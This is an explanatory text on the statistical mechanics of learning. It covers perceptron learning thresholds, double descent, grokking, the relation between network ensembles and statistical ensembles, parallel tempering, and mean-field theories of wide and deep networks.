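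Without noise, the jump comes at about 1.245 examples per weight, a value that *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) cites as a standard result. Géza Györgyi found the transition in 1990, and Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby analysed it in detail in 1992. Each label carries at most one bit, so determining N binary weights requires at least N examples. A student with overlap R agrees with all P examples with probability (1 − ε)^P. Multiplying this by the number of such students gives the average number that agree with every example, and above about 1.45 examples per weight, probably only the teacher does. As with storage, this average gives a valid upper bound but overestimates the true threshold.

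### Solutions that efficient algorithms cannot find

At 1.3 examples per weight, the data identify the teacher uniquely. A computer could find it by testing all 2^N weight vectors, but this is infeasible for N = 1,000, so a practical algorithm has to test far fewer.

The high-temperature formula shows why a search can fail. Just above a = 1.70, a student in the poor state must pass through overlaps near 0.96 to reach the teacher, and the free energy there is higher by about 0.054NT. The expected time to cross this barrier by random fluctuations grows roughly as exp(0.054N). This factor is about 200 with 100 weights and about 10^23 with 1,000. So few students are close to the teacher that entropy pulls the search back just before it succeeds. The hidden-colouring problem has the same structure, and simple searches miss its good state because they settle elsewhere.

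Another obstacle at low temperature is that typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated, so the nearest other solution differs in a sizeable fraction of the weights. Changing one weight at a time gives almost no sign of getting closer to a solution. Some algorithms nevertheless solve large storage problems, apparently because they find rare regions where solutions are dense.

These arguments apply to particular kinds of search and do not show that every efficient algorithm must fail. Systems of parity equations also have a glassy energy surface that traps local search, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. A better algorithm could reduce the number of examples that efficient learning requires, but no algorithm can identify the teacher from fewer than one example per weight.

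### A multilayer perceptron near interpolation

For decades such calculations mainly covered single layers, networks with a few hidden units, or very wide networks whose features barely change. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended them to multilayer perceptrons whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, d. The number of examples, n, is proportional to d², which makes it comparable to the number of weights. For instance, with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, the first layer has 20,000 weights, and n/d² = 2.5 means 100,000 examples.

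The teacher is a random network with the same architecture as the student, and its outputs are noisy. The student is given the distribution of the teacher's weights and uses the posterior distribution, so no method could achieve a lower error on these data. This ideal case also supports replica symmetry, because the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a student drawn from the posterior.

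The main new assumption is that, on a fresh input, the outputs of the teacher and of several sampled students are jointly normal. The calculation can then be done using only their correlation, which depends on a few order parameters. Some of these parameters measure how much the student's individual hidden units overlap with the teacher's. Another measures how well the student matches the quadratic part of the teacher's function, which the student can learn without identifying any single unit.

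For a network with one hidden layer, the theory predicts two phases. With few examples, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, while its hidden units remain unrelated to the teacher's. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because the error doesn't depend on how the teacher's individual weights are distributed. Beyond a critical number of examples, hidden units align with particular units of the teacher, which is called specialisation. Units with a strong influence on the output align first, so there are two transitions if the output weights take two different sizes, and infinitely many if they vary continuously.

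The shape of the learning curve depends on the units' response function. The tanh function has no quadratic part, so once the student has learned the linear part, more data don't reduce the error until specialisation begins. With two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second or at the same time, and the deeper teacher takes more data to learn.

Barbier and colleagues tested these predictions by sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose long moves. In runs with 200 inputs that started at the teacher's weights, the errors and overlaps closely matched the predictions. These runs confirm that the specialised state exists and has the predicted properties, but a real student does not know the teacher's weights and so cannot start there.

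Runs started from random weights quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then stalled. For teachers with equal or discrete output weights, the time to leave this plateau grew exponentially with d. The optimiser Adam also stalled, either near the universal error or at twice that value, the expected error of one sampled network rather than of an average over many. For output weights drawn from a normal distribution, the tests were inconclusive about whether learning is hard.

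The predictions also held when the inputs were shrunken MNIST digits, except when there were few examples. A random teacher still generated the labels, so only the inputs were realistic.

Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the formulas are exact for some response functions, including tanh with one hidden layer, and have a partial proof. They are less sure when the function has a quadratic part. For purely quadratic units, a rigorous solution by others rules out specialisation, but the new equations appear to predict it in narrower networks. The two free energies differ by at most about 1%, so numerical error may explain the disagreement. The formulas do not describe the course of training, so the evidence that training may not reach the predicted optimum comes from the stalled runs.

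### Double descent

In many experiments, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows, a curve called double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model first fits its training set exactly. In the classical picture, test error falls and then only rises, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data and one with too many fits the noise.

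The peak in linear regression can be derived in a short calculation. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) study a linear teacher that has d weights, labels N examples and adds noise of variance D. The student is also linear and minimises the squared error. Let ρ = d/N be the number of weights per example, the inverse of the ratio used for the perceptron.

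If ρ is below 1, the student can adjust its N predictions in d independent directions, so it absorbs a fraction ρ of the noise. The training error is D(1 − ρ). The absorbed noise distorts the weights. If the inputs have total squared length S along some direction, the fit turns label noise of variance D into a weight error of variance D/S. Close to ρ = 1, some directions have S near zero, and averaging 1/S over random inputs gives

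test error = D/(1 − ρ).

Above ρ = 1, the student fits all N labels exactly. Gradient descent moves the weights only along directions that appear in the training inputs, so a fraction (ρ − 1)/ρ of the directions keep their initial values forever. If C is the initial mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's weights,

test error = C(ρ − 1)/ρ + Dρ/(ρ − 1).

The first term is the error from directions in which the model never learns. The second term is the effect of noise, which spreads over better-conditioned directions as ρ grows. The table uses D = 1 and C = 10.

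| Weights per example (ρ) | Training error | Test error from noise | Test error from untrained directions | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 11 | 0.9 | 11.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.1 | 9 | 10.1 |

Li and Goldenfeld connect the threshold at ρ = 1 to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates fluctuation to response in equilibrium. Below the threshold, the effect of a small push on the weights dies away, and the theorem holds. The susceptibility, which is the total response over time, diverges at the threshold, as does the test error. Above the threshold, a fraction (ρ − 1)/ρ of the push remains forever because no training example opposes it. The weights never explore the whole space, which physicists call broken ergodicity, and the theorem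 fails. The response has the same mathematical form as that of a superconductor, where a current persists without a voltage.

The term "phase transition" is accurate for this model because the error diverges as 1/|1 − ρ| and the time to reach the final error grows as 1/(1 − ρ)². At the threshold, the error keeps growing as the square root of training time. Simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 examples agreed with the formulas. A penalty of strength λ on large weights replaces the divergence with a peak whose height is proportional to 1/√λ, much as the finite size of a physical sample rounds off a phase transition. Stopping training early also avoids most of the peak.

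The model is less successful at explaining why large networks generalise. Li and Goldenfeld attribute good generalisation above the threshold to the persistent memory of the initial weights, since the student cannot fit noise along directions in which its weights never move. But it cannot learn the teacher along those directions either. As ρ grows, the test error approaches C + D, the error of an untrained student. In the table this limit is 11, and for every ρ above the threshold the error is larger than the 2 reached at ρ = 0.5. If C is no larger than D, training above the threshold never helps. The model also lacks the first descent, because the student has the same form as the teacher at every size.

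Models whose number of parameters can grow while the task stays the same do better. Huang and Deng note that exact calculations of the peak also exist for kernel methods and random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a random network. For nonlinear deep networks, they consider the phase transition a useful analogy that lacks a complete theory. Li and Goldenfeld expect similar scaling laws in other architectures but know of no demonstration that the behaviour near the threshold is universal.

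### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training set early but performs badly on new examples for a long period before its test accuracy rises quickly. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in networks learning modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder of a + b after division by 97.

Something much simpler than a phase transition can produce this sudden rise. Suppose a network has two weights, the training examples depend only on w₁, and new inputs also depend on w₂, whose correct value is zero. Gradient descent fits w₁ within 50 steps. Only weight decay changes w₂, shrinking it by 0.1% per step from a starting value of 10. If each test answer becomes correct once w₂ falls below a limit that varies by input from 0.5 to 2, test accuracy rises from 0 to 100% between about steps 1,600 and 3,000. The rise looks abrupt on the logarithmic time axis common in such plots, although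 w₂ decays smoothly throughout and the example has no barrier, no competition between phases and no large-system limit.

Some solvable models do have a transition. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rubin and colleagues that maps grokking to a first-order transition in two-layer teacher–student networks, and models by Žunkovič and Ilievski with exact critical exponents and grokking-time distributions. It also cites reports of similar delays in linear regression, which suggests that the delay doesn't always have the same cause.

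Cullen and colleagues separate the question of which solution is statistically preferred from the question of when training reaches it. They measure preference with the local learning coefficient λ. Near a minimum, the volume of weights with a loss within δ of the lowest value shrinks roughly as δ^λ. For one weight with loss w², λ is 1/2, while for the flatter loss w⁴ it is 1/4. With n examples, the free energy of a basin, in units where T = 1, is approximately

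F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the training loss at the minimum. If two basins fit the data equally well but their coefficients differ by 5, then with 1,000 examples the simpler one has about 1000⁵ = 10^15 times the posterior probability.

Under this formula, the preferred basin can change suddenly as the number of examples grows. In grokking, the number of examples is fixed while training time varies, and F does not include training time, so Cullen and colleagues do not derive the delay before generalisation. They calculate λ for networks with quadratic units and show in experiments on modular addition that estimates of λ during training track the start of generalisation. This supports the idea that the network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one, but it does not establish what triggers the move.

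The distribution of delays could help distinguish the explanations. If a network has to cross a barrier by chance, the delay should vary widely between otherwise identical runs and grow steeply with the height of the barrier. If a weight is slowly decaying, the delay should be nearly the same in every run, and doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

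## What do ensembles of networks owe to statistical ensembles?

In physics, an ensemble is a probability distribution over all the states a system might be in, while in machine learning it is several trained networks with a rule for combining their predictions. When the networks are drawn from the Boltzmann distribution over weights, they are a sample from a statistical ensemble. Their average prediction then estimates an average over that distribution, just as the Los Alamos group estimated the pressure of a fluid from sampled arrangements of particles. Most network ensembles come from separate training runs instead, and these are not guaranteed to follow a Boltzmann distribution.

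### One random network or the average of many

*Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1991) compares two ways of using a probability distribution over networks. The Gibbs algorithm picks one network at random from all those that fit the training examples. This is the zero-temperature limit of Boltzmann sampling with the number of training errors as the energy. The Bayes algorithm takes a majority vote over all of them. For a perceptron with d weights that learns from m examples labelled by a teacher, with m much larger than d, the error is about 0.62d/m for Gibbs and 0.44d/m for Bayes, a ratio of √2.

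The factor comes from the overlaps. Suppose a random student has overlap R with the teacher. The teacher also fits every example, so it is statistically indistinguishable from one more random student, and two students have overlap R with each other as well. Now average the weight vectors of K students. The parts that the students share add up, while the parts in which they differ partly cancel, so the average vector is shorter than each student's. After rescaling it to full length, its overlap with the teacher is

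R / √(R + (1 − R)/K),

which approaches √R as K grows. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give the same limit for the Bayes vote. With R = 0.9, one student has an error of 14.4%, the average of two 12.5%, the average of ten 10.8%, and the average of infinitely many 10.2%. When R is close to 1, taking its square root halves the distance 1 − R, and the error is proportional to the square root of that distance.

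Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon reached the same optimum as the vote with a single perceptron, using gradient descent on a specially derived cost function. In networks with hidden layers, averaging weights can fail badly, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. An ensemble of such networks has to average predictions instead.

A random student's expected squared error is exactly twice that of the students' average output, as *The committee machine* (2018) shows for a network with one hidden layer. Given the data, the teacher's output and a random student's output are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance v, the expected squared difference between the two outputs is 2v, while between the teacher's output and the distribution's mean it is v.

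Both ratios assume that the teacher comes from the distribution the student uses. Without that assumption, a vote can be worse than a random member. If 51% of the networks are wrong on the same tenth of inputs and every network is right on the rest, a random network errs 5.1% of the time and the vote errs 10% of the time. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives the general bound that the vote errs at most twice as often as a random member, and notes that the vote usually does much better.

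### Parallel tempering

Using the average requires sampling from the distribution. At a low temperature, a single Langevin or Metropolis run can stay in one minimum for an impractically long time. Parallel tempering, also known as replica exchange, runs several copies of the system at different temperatures and occasionally swaps the states of two copies. Physicists Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang introduced an early version for spin glasses in 1986, but *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) credits the algorithm to Geyer in statistics (1991) and, independently, to Hukushima and Nemoto in physics (1996).

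Two copies with energies E₁ and E₂ have a joint probability proportional to exp(−E₁/T₁ − E₂/T₂). Applying the Metropolis rule to a swap gives the acceptance probability

min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(E₁ − E₂)]).

In the row of three states with energies 1, 3 and 0, one copy runs at T = 0.25 and another at T = 1. From the left state, the cold copy accepts the climb of 2 about once in 3,000 attempts, and the hot copy about once in seven. When the hot copy is in the right state and the cold copy is still in the left, a swap always succeeds. The reverse swap succeeds only 5% of the time, which keeps each copy at its own Boltzmann distribution. Simulated annealing does not guarantee correct Boltzmann averages.

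Swaps require neighbouring temperatures to have overlapping energies, so large systems need many copies. In a quadratic bowl with d weights, the average energy is dT/2. With a million weights, copies at T and 1.1T differ by about 50,000T in energy, and a typical swap has a probability of around exp(−4,500). Temperatures 0.1% apart make swaps common, but covering a tenfold range then takes about 2,300 copies. Flat directions in a real network ease the problem somewhat.

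Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to network weights. *Langevin-gradient parallel tempering for Bayesian neural learning* (2018) combines it with Langevin moves. *Non-convex Learning via Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2020) extends it to deep networks and mini-batches. Estimating the energies from mini-batches adds noise to the exponent, and the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average, so the copies swap too often. In the three-state example, if each energy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5, the exponential would be 9.5 times too large on average. Subtracting a term proportional to the variance of the estimates corrects this. *Non-reversible Parallel Tempering for Deep Posterior Approximation* (2022) uses this correction with a whole ladder of temperatures.

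The main limitation is still the computation that the extra copies require. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, reduce it by running the hot copy on rough gradients, which take less computation. This works because gradient noise raises the effective temperature. They tested the method on mixtures of normal distributions and on a physics problem, which are much easier targets than a large network.

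### Voting and disagreement

Most people who combine networks never try to sample from a Boltzmann distribution. In 1990 Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon proposed training several networks from different random starts and letting the majority decide. Training ends in different local minima, so the networks make different mistakes. If five networks each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority errs 5.8% of the time. With 15 networks, it errs 0.4% of the time. This argument doesn't come from physics. Condorcet applied it to juries in 1785. Real ensembles err more often than these figures suggest because some inputs are hard for all the networks.

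Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, made the role of disagreement exact for squared error. Let f be the correct output, Vₖ the output of network k, and V the average output. Write f − Vₖ as (f − V) + (V − Vₖ), square it, and average over the networks. The cross term vanishes because the deviations V − Vₖ average to zero, which leaves

(f − V)² = average of (f − Vₖ)² − average of (Vₖ − V)².

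The error of the ensemble is the average error of its members minus their disagreement.

Suppose the correct output is 10 and two networks give 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Their mean output is 10.5, and each is 2.5 away from it, so the disagreement is 2.5² = 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. If the outputs are 12 and 13 instead, the individual errors are still 4 and 9, but the disagreement is 0.25 and the ensemble's error is 6.25. This is lower than the networks' average error of 6.5 but higher than the better network's error of 4.

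This is algebra, and it holds for any predictors. It is useful in practice because disagreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on a square wave, each time adding the example on which the networks disagreed most out of 800 random inputs. The ensemble generalised significantly better than with randomly chosen examples. Disagreement gives only a lower bound on the members' average error, though, since networks can agree on a wrong answer.

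### Why overfitted members can help

Krogh then returned to physics to study how to train the members. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh (1996) solved a model of linear students exactly in the thermodynamic limit. Each student minimises its squared training error plus a weight-decay penalty, and training noise gives its weights a Boltzmann distribution. Each member of the network ensemble in this model is therefore one draw from a statistical ensemble.

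A single student does best when its weight decay equals the variance of the label noise, and it overfits when the decay is smaller. Their formulas give the following errors when there are as many examples as weights, the label noise has variance 0.2 and there is no training noise. On this scale, a student with all weights at zero has error 1.

| Weight decay | Data for each student | Error of one student | Error of a very large ensemble |
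|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | A random 73% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | All | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the first row every student is identical, so averaging changes nothing. In the second, each student fits the noise in its own part of the data, and averaging cancels much of the resulting error. Averaging cannot remove the error caused by too much weight decay, because it pulls every student towards zero in the same way. The ensemble of overfitted students still performs only as well as a single student with the ideal weight decay.

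Training noise gives the ensemble an advantage over a single student. At a temperature of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.05, the noise adds 0.40 to the error of one student trained on all the data, but only 0.04 to the error of ten averaged students. At higher temperatures, the noise alone makes the students so different that giving them smaller training sets no longer helps.

Ensembles of language models also benefit from overfitted members. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights for multiple passes over 200 million tokens of text. A large ensemble did best when its members were trained with more passes and less weight decay than was best for a single model. Training the members this way lowered the estimated loss of an infinitely large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27.

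### Errors that come from the random start

Averaging over initialisations also reduces the peak in double descent. Let A be the average squared error of one network, and B the average product of the errors of two networks trained on the same data from different starts. An ensemble of K networks then has error

B + (A − B)/K.

The difference A − B is the variance due to initialisation, and B contains everything the networks share, including the effects of an unlucky training set. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) calculates both terms for random-feature models, in which each initialisation draws a new set of random features. Near the interpolation threshold, averaging ten models removes most of the peak in test error.

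Averaging does not work for every peak. In the linear regression model of Li and Goldenfeld, the peak comes entirely from the data. The minimum is unique below the threshold, so all starts lead to the same weights and averaging changes nothing.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) uses dynamical mean-field theory to follow A and B through repeated passes over the same data. With as many features as examples and no label noise, A eventually grows as the square root of training time, while B stays bounded. A larger ensemble can therefore be trained for longer. In one case the best stopping time grows as K^(2/3), so with eight times as many members, each should train four times as long. In the paper's language-model experiments, averaging also reduced the late rise in validation loss and postponed the best stopping point.

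### Separate runs and branches of one run

Training K networks takes K times as much computation as training one. Sampling all K from a single run avoids this, but Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan found in 2019 that networks sampled along one run make similar predictions, while networks from separate random starts differ much more. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how disagreement depends on the amount of training that networks share. They trained small character-level models, branched each run at various points, and gave the branches the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted curve, branches that share the first 2.5% of training disagree about 17% less than independent runs, and branches that share half disagree 63% less. Training only small add-on matrices (LoRA) from a late branching point reduced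 disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

These results are evidence against treating a training run as a sampler in equilibrium. If training reached equilibrium, the starting point would no longer matter, and two branches would end up as different as two separate runs. Separate runs don't sample the Boltzmann distribution either. How often they end in a given basin depends on how many starting points lead there, whereas the Boltzmann probability depends on the basin's free energy. Deep ensembles (sets of separately trained deep networks) therefore resemble a statistical ensemble mainly in that their members are spread over several basins.

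### Several networks or one larger one

When fresh data are scarce, an ensemble makes better use of computation than one larger network. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single, well-regularised model would approach a loss of 3.43 on their 200 million tokens as its size went to infinity. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each did better. The 3.43 figure is an extrapolation from models of up to 1.4 billion weights, but it varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds. On 100 million tokens, Yang and colleagues found that an ensemble of four models beat one model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token, for the same product of weights and training tokens.

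*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that an ensemble of two or more networks becomes worthwhile when the available compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 arithmetic operations, where U is the number of distinct tokens. The threshold is about 2 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens, and doubling the data raises it almost fourfold.

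When data is repeated less, most ensembles still do worse than a larger single model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found this by comparing the loss of pairs and triples of language models with that of single models of the same total size or training compute, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. They used a log-loss counterpart of Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, in which disagreement again equals the ensemble's improvement over its average member. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 31% and the error left after averaging by about 42%. If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually overtake single models, but the predicted size at which this happens depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

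An ensemble also takes more computation to run, because every member has to process every input. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by training one model with 300 million weights on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of its size.

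## What do mean-field theories of wide networks predict?

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, so the effects of their random starting weights partly cancel. A similar cancellation happens inside a single wide network, because each unit sums signals from all the units in the layer below. The average of N nearly independent signals fluctuates by about 1/√N of their spread, which is 10% for 100 units and 1% for 10,000.

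The width N plays the same role as the number of particles in a gas. Nobody can predict the activity of a particular unit in a random network, but averages over a very wide layer are almost the same for every random start. The mean-field equations for Boltzmann machines can be badly wrong when a few strong weights dominate. In a wide network each weight is small, so mean-field equations can become exact as N grows.

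### Signals in a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how signals travel through a deep network before any training. They gave each weight a normal distribution with variance σw²/N, and each bias, a constant added to a unit's input, a normal distribution with variance σb². The input to a unit is then a sum of many small random terms, so in a wide layer it is close to normal. Its variance q changes from one layer to the next as

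q′ = σw² ⟨φ(√q z)²⟩ + σb²,

where φ is the response function of the units and the brackets average over a standard normal z. After a few layers q settles at a fixed value.

For two different inputs, such as two photographs, the interesting quantity is the correlation c between the signals they produce in the same layer. Once q has settled,

c′ = (σw² ⟨φ(u₁)φ(u₂)⟩ + σb²) / q,

where u₁ and u₂ are normal with variance q and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always stays at 1. If the inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the small gap 1 − c by

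χ = σw² ⟨φ′(√q z)²⟩.

The averages are easy to calculate if φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Then ⟨φ(u₁)φ(u₂)⟩ is (2/π) arcsin(2qc/(1 + 2q)). With σw² = 1 and σb² = 1/6, q settles at 0.5 and χ is 0.74. The correlation between two inputs rises from 0.2 to 0.46 after one layer, 0.87 after five and 0.97 after ten, so a deep network of this kind soon responds almost identically to all inputs. With σw² = 2.41 and no biases, χ is 1.27. The correlation between two nearly identical inputs falls from 0.99 to about 0.9 after ten layers and 0.57 after twenty, and keeps falling towards zero.

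Poole and colleagues call the first case the ordered phase and the second the chaotic phase. The boundary, at χ = 1, is often called the edge of chaos. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains intuitively that inputs become indistinguishable in the ordered phase because the biases, which are the same for every input, outweigh the weighted signals. In simulations with 1,000 units per layer and the tanh response function, individual networks followed the recursion closely. Lengths typically settled within about four layers, and correlations took about 20.

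Poole and colleagues also showed that the chaotic phase lets a network compute very complicated functions. When the input moves along a smooth curve, the signals trace out a curve that becomes more tangled with each layer. Its total curvature grows exponentially with depth but not with width. A shallow network would need an enormous number of units to do the same. However, gradient descent may still fail to find a useful function among those the network can represent.

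### Choosing the initial weights

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used the recursion to predict which deep networks can be trained at all. In the ordered phase, the gap 1 − c shrinks as exp(−l/ξ) after l layers, with a depth scale of

ξ = 1/|ln χ|.

At the edge of chaos ξ is infinite, and differences between inputs survive through many more layers. During training, each layer multiplies the average squared size of the gradients passing back through it by the same number, χ. With χ = 0.9, 100 layers shrink this average to about 0.00003 of its original value. With χ = 1.1, they enlarge it about 14,000 times. Programmers had long known these problems as vanishing and exploding gradients.

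The gradient calculation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. The calculation was still accurate in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, except close to the boundary, where the finite width mattered.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For both datasets and two optimisers, training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 600 at χ = 0.99. They had no explanation for the factor of six. The theory also predicted the effect of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. With dropout, two copies of the same input no longer stay identical, so the critical point disappears. Dropping 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

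Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) applied the theory in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* to train plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers, without the shortcuts between layers (residual connections) that very deep networks normally use. Setting χ = 1 is not enough at that depth, because a layer can preserve the average squared size of a small change while stretching some directions and shrinking others, and these differences compound over thousands of layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore started from random convolutions that preserve the length of every signal.

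These results concern only whether a network can fit its training data. The networks in the Schoenholz experiments reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on new CIFAR-10 images. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which starting at the edge of chaos was not enough for good generalisation. The original theory excluded unbounded response functions such as the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2024), how to accurately determine the trainable range for a given architecture was still an open problem, despite considerable work on corrections for finite width.

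### Two ways to scale the output

During training the weights stop being independent random numbers, and what happens in the limit of infinite width depends on a choice that looks like a technicality. A network with one hidden layer of N neurons has the output

f(x) = (1/Nˢ) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x),

and the two usual choices for s are 1/2 and 1.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If every neuron moves a distance δ in a helpful direction, the sum changes by about Nδ, and the output changes by that amount divided by N^s. With s = 1/2, the output changes by about √N δ, so each neuron only has to move about 1/√N, which is 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons. With s = 1, the output changes by about δ, so each neuron has to move a distance of about 1, however many there are.

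| | Sum divided by √N | Sum divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | Random, of order 1 | Close to zero |
| Movement of each neuron | About 1/√N | About 1 |
| Features (what the neurons respond to) | Almost unchanged | Change during training |
| Description at infinite width | Linear regression on fixed random features | A moving density of neurons |

In the √N case the movements are so small that the network is effectively linear in its weights. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output for another, and here it keeps its initial value. For squared loss on P examples, gradient descent with small steps gives

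df(x)/dt = −(1/P) Σ K(x, xₖ)(f(xₖ) − yₖ).

This is a linear equation with known coefficients, so theorists can solve it and predict the test error. The drawback, as Simon and colleagues describe, is that such networks do not learn features. A network that can discover that only three of 1,000 input directions matter needs far less data than one limited to its initial features, so the kernel theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. The theory may fit fine-tuning better, since there is evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime when fine-tuned.

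The distinction also exists in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others in which a network of 200 neurons was trained to match a teacher network with three. They divided the output by N, then multiplied it by a constant. With a multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Researchers call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy". Simon and colleagues compare the lazy regime to a metal bar that springs back after a light load, and the rich regime to a bar whose internal structure changes under a heavy one.

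### Neurons as a density

With the 1/N scaling, the output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on their distribution. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen proved in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2018) that SGD then follows an equation for the density of neurons. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Chizat and Bach, developed the same idea that year.

Let θ = (a, w) be the weights of one neuron and ψ(x; θ) = aφ(w·x) its contribution. If ρ(θ) is the density of neurons, then f(x) = ∫ψ(x; θ)ρ(θ)dθ. With the learning rate scaled so that neurons move at a finite speed, each neuron slides down a potential Ψ, which for squared loss is

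Ψ(θ; ρ) = average over the data of (f(x) − y) ψ(x; θ).

No neuron appears or vanishes, so the density obeys a transport equation:

**∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).**

The same equation describes smoke carried by wind, except that here the wind depends on where the smoke is. Expanding the potential gives two terms. The term with −y draws neurons towards features that help to predict the labels, and the term with f pushes them away from features that other neurons already provide. The neurons therefore behave like particles that are attracted by an external field and repel each other when they provide similar features.

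The squared loss is a complicated function of the weights, but it is convex in ρ because the network's output is linear in ρ. For example, if a third network is built from half of the neurons of each of two trained networks, its output is the average of their outputs, so its loss cannot exceed the average of their losses. Convexity alone does not guarantee that training will succeed, because neurons move continuously and cannot jump to a distant useful feature. If no neuron starts where it could reach that feature, training may never find it.

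### Adding noise to the density

Noise solves this problem in principle. If each neuron receives random kicks of temperature T and a penalty λ|θ|²/2 on its weights, the equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇(Ψ + λ|θ|²/2)) + T∇²ρ,

and it lowers the free energy

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + (λ/2)∫|θ|²ρ dθ + T∫ρ ln ρ dθ.

This is again an average energy minus T times an entropy. The motion is called mean-field Langevin dynamics. At the minimum, ρ is proportional to exp(−(Ψ(θ; ρ) + λ|θ|²/2)/T). ρ appears on both sides of this equation, as the magnetisation does in the equation for a mean-field magnet. The equation has only one solution because F is convex in ρ, whereas the mean-field equations for two strongly coupled spins have two stable solutions.

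The rate at which training approaches the solution is harder to establish than for ordinary Langevin dynamics. There the energy surface stays fixed, while here it changes whenever the neurons move, as *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) points out. The usual condition is a log-Sobolev inequality. A density ν satisfies it with constant α if, for every density μ,

KL(μ‖ν) ≤ (1/2α) ∫ μ |∇ ln(μ/ν)|² dθ.

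The right side measures how fast the density would still be changing under Langevin dynamics. The inequality therefore rules out a density that is far from ν but barely changing, for example because a high barrier slows it. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) requires the inequality to hold, with the same α, for the Boltzmann distribution of the changing potential at every time during training. The gap between F and its minimum then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αTt).

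*Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) shows that the condition holds if the neurons' outputs and the slope of the loss are bounded and the penalty is quadratic. The penalty alone would give α = λ/T. If Ψ can vary between −B and B, the bound on α falls by a factor of exp(4B/T). With B = 1, this factor is about 55 at T = 1 and about 2 × 10^17 at T = 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence at any temperature, but it guarantees a reasonable running time only at high temperatures, where the noise keeps the loss high. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* also proves convergence to the lowest loss under a falling temperature, but the temperature has to fall logarithmically, as in Hajek's theorem, so cooling does not avoid the problem.

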